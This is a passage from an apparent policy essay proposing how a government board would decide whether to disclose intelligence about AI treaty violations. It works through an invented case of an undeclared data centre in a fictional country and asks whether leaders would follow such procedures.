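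A board would make the decisions. Its members would come from the intelligence agencies, the foreign ministry, the prosecutors' office, the export-control office, the cyber defence agency and the government's AI testing centre. A national security official from outside these agencies would chair the board. The agency that made the discovery could argue its case but would not run the secretariat. The board would have seven days to decide, or 24 hours in an emergency.

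By default, the board would confidentially refer the finding to allies who could help or to an international body, and would brief the legislature's intelligence committees. It would depart from that default in certain situations:

| Situation | Level of disclosure |
|---|---|
| Even a confidential referral would put a source in immediate danger | Silence, for up to 30 days at a time |
| The accused government may not know about the project, or could quietly stop it | Private notice |
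| Many people outside government need to protect themselves | A public statement naming no one |
| Private efforts have failed or would be useless, and evidence the government can afford to lose supports the charge | A named accusation with evidence |
| The end of each year | Totals, in bands that start at zero |

The policy would not ordinarily allow the government to accuse anyone by name without evidence. The head of government could still do so, but would have to record the reasons and send them to the intelligence committees within a week.

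Before the government accused anyone by name, three reviewers with security clearances would examine all the evidence, including anything a foreign partner or company had restricted. If a partner refused to let them see its evidence, the government could not rely on that evidence in public. At least one reviewer would be an AI engineer, and none could have a financial interest in the accused or its competitors. They would have three days to check that the draft accusation matched the evidence and that every published detail could have come from a source officials were willing to lose.

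The board would review every decision within 90 days. If the government had kept quiet, the board would ask whether the reason still applied, and if it had made a claim, whether it could now release more evidence. Officials would keep a list of the evidence behind each public claim. If a source proved unreliable, they would have 14 days to publish a correction as prominently as the original claim, admitting the error without identifying the source.

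### An invented case

Suppose an international agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues, and also requires states to declare any data centre above 5 megawatts. On 1 June an engineer in an imaginary country, Norland, contacts a foreign embassy. She reports that her government is training a model on 9,000 H100s outside the town of Velm. The run began on 1 May and should finish at the end of August. At 40% of the chips' rated speed, the run would use about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, or 38 times the limit.

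Satellite images partly confirm her account. They show a new building with power and cooling equipment for about 15 megawatts, which is enough for 9,000 H100s. They can't show which chips are inside or what the chips are doing. Analysts have high confidence that Norland has an undeclared data centre above the limit, but only moderate confidence that the training run took place, because the evidence for it comes from one person.

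The board meets on 3 June. About 40 people know the number of chips and 12 know when the run should finish, so both facts fall below the minimum of 50. The board refers the satellite evidence to the agreement's inspectors and briefs two allies. It also decides to notify Norland privately. Norland's government runs the project and might use the warning to hide the model, but it can't hide the building, and other countries would find it easier to dismiss an accusation made without a private request first.

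Officials compare two drafts of a public statement. The first says that Norland has been training a prohibited model since May on about 9,000 chips. The second says only that Norland has an undeclared data centre of about 15 megawatts. They estimate how Norland's security service would react to each, using Bayes' rule and invented probabilities:

| Possible source | Suspicion before | Chance of first draft | Suspicion after first draft | Chance of second draft | Suspicion after second draft |
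|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite imagery | 50% | 0.02 | 5% | 0.6 | 60% |
| Purchase records | 30% | 0.2 | 32% | 0.4 | 24% |
| Insider | 20% | 0.6 | 63% | 0.4 | 16% |

The first draft would more than triple the suspicion that an insider had talked, while the second would slightly reduce it, so the board chooses the second. The engineer reads it through a secure channel and notes that only six people saw the delivery schedule for the cooling units that arrived in April. Officials remove the sentence about the units at the engineer's request.

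On 8 June an ambassador asks Norland to declare the site and admit inspectors within a week. Norland replies that the building is a warehouse. The reviewers approve the draft, and on 18 June the government publishes the statement with the images:

> Norland has an undeclared data centre near the town of Velm. The satellite images published today show power and cooling equipment for about 15 megawatts of computing. Under the agreement, Norland must declare any data centre above 5 megawatts. We have high confidence that this site is a data centre above that limit. The images do not show what its computers are doing. On 8 June we asked Norland to declare the site and admit inspectors. It has refused. Three independent reviewers have examined the evidence and agree with this finding. We call on Norland to admit inspectors now. We will report again by 15 July, and if any part of this statement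 proves wrong, we will correct it publicly.

The statement doesn't claim that satellites led to the discovery, which would be false. It accuses Norland only of failing to declare the site, a charge that anyone with the images can examine. If the engineer is wrong about the training run, the government won't have to withdraw anything. The sentence about reviewers would appear in every accusation, so Norland can't infer from it that secret evidence exists.

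The statement may also understate the truth. Some countries will see a dispute about paperwork and do nothing while the run continues, so the board sets its review for 15 July, about six weeks before the model should be finished. If inspectors still have not been let in by then, the board can offer the engineer and her family a way out of Norland and then consider announcing the training run. It might reasonably act sooner if the model seemed likely to be dangerous.

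Without the satellite images, the government would not make a public statement in June. It would have one source whom it could not expose and no evidence it could safely disclose. It would look for more evidence while the inspectors and allies did what they could in private.

### Would leaders follow the policy?

In a crisis, a president or prime minister might ignore the board, the reviewers and the deadlines. A US president can declassify information at will and announce it within minutes. Kratsios publicly accused Moonshot of distillation on social media without publishing any evidence. A leader who wants to stay silent can be just as hard to constrain, as Trump reportedly was over Megaspeed. Procedures that depend on the executive are also easy to dismantle. The White House abolished the post of cybersecurity coordinator, who directed the software-flaw process, about six months after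 publishing the rules for that process.

No policy can prevent this, but officials can have material ready for a leader to use. Truman's officials could send out careful answers within minutes of his sudden decision in 1949, and the three governments could respond to Iran's letter within days in 2009, because they had prepared their material beforehand. A leader in a hurry is more likely to use a checked statement that already exists than to wait for a new one.

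Most cases would also never become crises. Officials would usually handle a smuggled shipment or a group of false accounts, and they tend to follow written rules and can get into trouble for breaking them. For cases that reach a leader, a legislature could require by law that any override be recorded and reported, so that the leader could not abolish the requirement by executive order. The record would let legislators find out afterwards who had warned against a reckless announcement and whether the leader had seen the warning, though it would not stop the announcement itself.
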